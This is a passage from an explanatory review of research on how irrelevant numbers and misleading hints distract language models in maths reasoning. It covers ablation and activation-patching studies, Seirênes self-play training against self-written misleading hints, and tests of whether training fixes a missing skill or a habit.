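To show that something inside a model causes an error, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows the need for this test in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two of the first layer's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when switched off.

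*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) applied this kind of test to distraction in language models and found that a model becomes more likely to output a word just because it occurred in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment. The researchers searched for the attention heads responsible and set their outputs to zero. This greatly weakened the effect and moved the output back towards what the model would have produced without the distracting text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to whole sentences, looking for the smallest set of heads whose removal eliminates the effect.

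This is good evidence that some distraction has an identifiable cause inside the model. But entrainment can explain only part of the errors that irrelevant numbers cause. It makes any number in the prompt more likely to reappear, while Qu and Gomes found that the same number lowered accuracy far more in a NoOp clause than in a harmless description. *Llama See, Llama Do* does report, however, that meaning affects the strength of entrainment, and that false statements have a larger effect than true ones.

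Researchers can also replace an activation instead of removing it, a method called activation patching. They run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used patching on questions with a cue pointing to a particular answer. In several model families, it found a small set of attention heads in the middle and late layers that respond to these cues. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used patching on multi-step arithmetic to test whether an internal state causes a written step or the final answer.

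The same method would suit the kiwi problem. Researchers could take a model that answers 185, replace its activations at "five of them were a bit smaller" with those from a harmless phrase of equal length, and see which replacements restore the correct answer, 190. This would show where in the model the error arises, but not whether the model computes the clause's relevance incorrectly or doesn't compute it at all.

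### Training a model against its own distractions

If a model can learn to ignore distractors, that may also show why it failed before. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained each model to play both an adversary and a reasoner. The adversary writes plausible hints that lead towards a wrong solution, and the reasoner has to solve the problem despite them.

For each maths problem, the model first makes eight attempts without a hint. Acting as the adversary, it then writes two misleading hints, and it makes eight attempts with each. The adversary's reward for a hint is the success rate without the hint minus the success rate with it. If the model solves the plain problem in seven of eight attempts but only three of eight with a hint, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. The reward can only be small if the model rarely solves the problem without a hint. As the reasoner, the model is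 rewarded for every correct answer, with or without a hint, so the hints have to change as it learns to resist them.

Zhang and colleagues describe the typical hint as a half-true continuation of the mathematics that exploits a tempting shortcut, which makes it different from an irrelevant sentence about an oven. Hints written by the 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of even much stronger GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points.

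The main test used ordinary problems without hints. The table shows average scores on seven sets of competition and university-level maths problems, compared with standard reinforcement learning on the same computing budget.

| Model | Before training | Standard training | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% or 53.7%, depending on the method | 58.0% |
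| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Seirênes raised the scores by 7.2 to 10.2 points, about 4 to 6 points more than standard training did. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed hints, written before training began. Even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote these, they helped less than hints that changed along with the model. Learning to resist misleading hints therefore seems to have made the model better at maths in general, perhaps because it produces tempting shortcuts of its own.

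The results on other kinds of distractor are mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy Qwen3-4B lost when they added distractors written by Gemini 3 Flash. The loss fell from 9.39 to 4.91 on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and from 19.03 to 16.21 on elementary science questions. But it didn't improve on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences, the closest match to GSM-IC, where it went from 2.96 to 3.05. The model had lost so little on these problems to begin with that there wasn't much room for improvement.

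Even the improvements may not come from the misleading hints. This comparison doesn't include a model given the same amount of standard reinforcement learning, so any training that made the model better at answering questions might have reduced the losses too.

*Lost in the Noise* compares two ways of training models with noisy contexts, rewarding them either for correct answers alone or also for quoting the information that helps to answer the question. Across three models, the additional reward improved the average over all 11 benchmarks for every model and every kind of distractor. On AIME with related documents added, however, Qwen3-4B scored 14.4% before training, 27.2% after training with the answer reward and 25.5% with both rewards. Qwen3-30B scored 55.3% before training and slightly lower after either kind. Quoting a helpful source may be of little use for competition problems because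 there is no helpful document to find.

Training on example solutions worked much worse than reinforcement learning. It lowered the average scores of both Qwen3 models with every kind of distractor, usually by about a third. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model has already learned. If training fails, the cause may therefore be the method rather than the model's inability to learn.

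### What it means if training helps

If a model subtracts the small rolls before training but ignores them afterwards, training may have taught it to tell which numbers matter. Or the model may already have been able to tell, and training broke its habit of using every number. Or training may have taught it to recognise only one kind of distractor, leaving it just as easily misled by others.

A missing skill is a plausible explanation for the failures of very small models. It is less plausible for larger models, because they often succeed without further training. For example, code-davinci-002 succeeded on GSM-IC when it had 20 attempts, and ChatGPT succeeded on the kiwi problem after a warning.

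The habit explanation fits those results better, and it also fits the iGSM model, which was trained throughout on problems with unnecessary quantities and hardly ever used them. If the habit comes from problems in which everything matters, more training on such problems should strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with three versions of Qwen3-4B that other projects had trained with helpful hints or reference solutions. In school maths, irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of all three more than that of the original model, by 3.57 to 7.39 against 2.96. On the academic multiple-choice questions, though, all three lost slightly less than the original.

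Similar evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to 506 images, and people checked that the correct answers stayed the same. The ordinary model Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The reasoning models were about as robust as the ordinary ones when the images were blurred or otherwise degraded instead, so weaker visual perception can't explain the difference. Reasoning training seems to have made these models more likely to use whatever details were in the image. This may not carry over to text, since the reasoning models in †DAGGER kept more of their accuracy than the ordinary ones.

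A habit should be fairly easy to break, however, and breaking it should help with every kind of distractor. On GSM-IC, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. In GSM-DC, the benefit of training with distractors mostly disappeared on problems longer than those in training, and Seirênes brought no improvement on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences. Training seems instead to help only with the kind of problem it covers.

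A repair that fails doesn't settle the matter either, because the training may have been too narrow, as GSM-Symbolic's fine-tuning on 50 templates was.

Probing a model before the training could help show whether it can't recognize irrelevant numbers or uses them out of habit. Researchers could check whether an open model's activations distinguish the small rolls from the rolls sold, even when the model goes on to subtract both. If they do, the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it, and training probably changes a habit. If a probe finds the distinction only after training, the model has probably learned something new. Researchers would also need to test the trained model on kinds of distractor it had never seen, to check that the improvement isn't limited to the kinds used in training.
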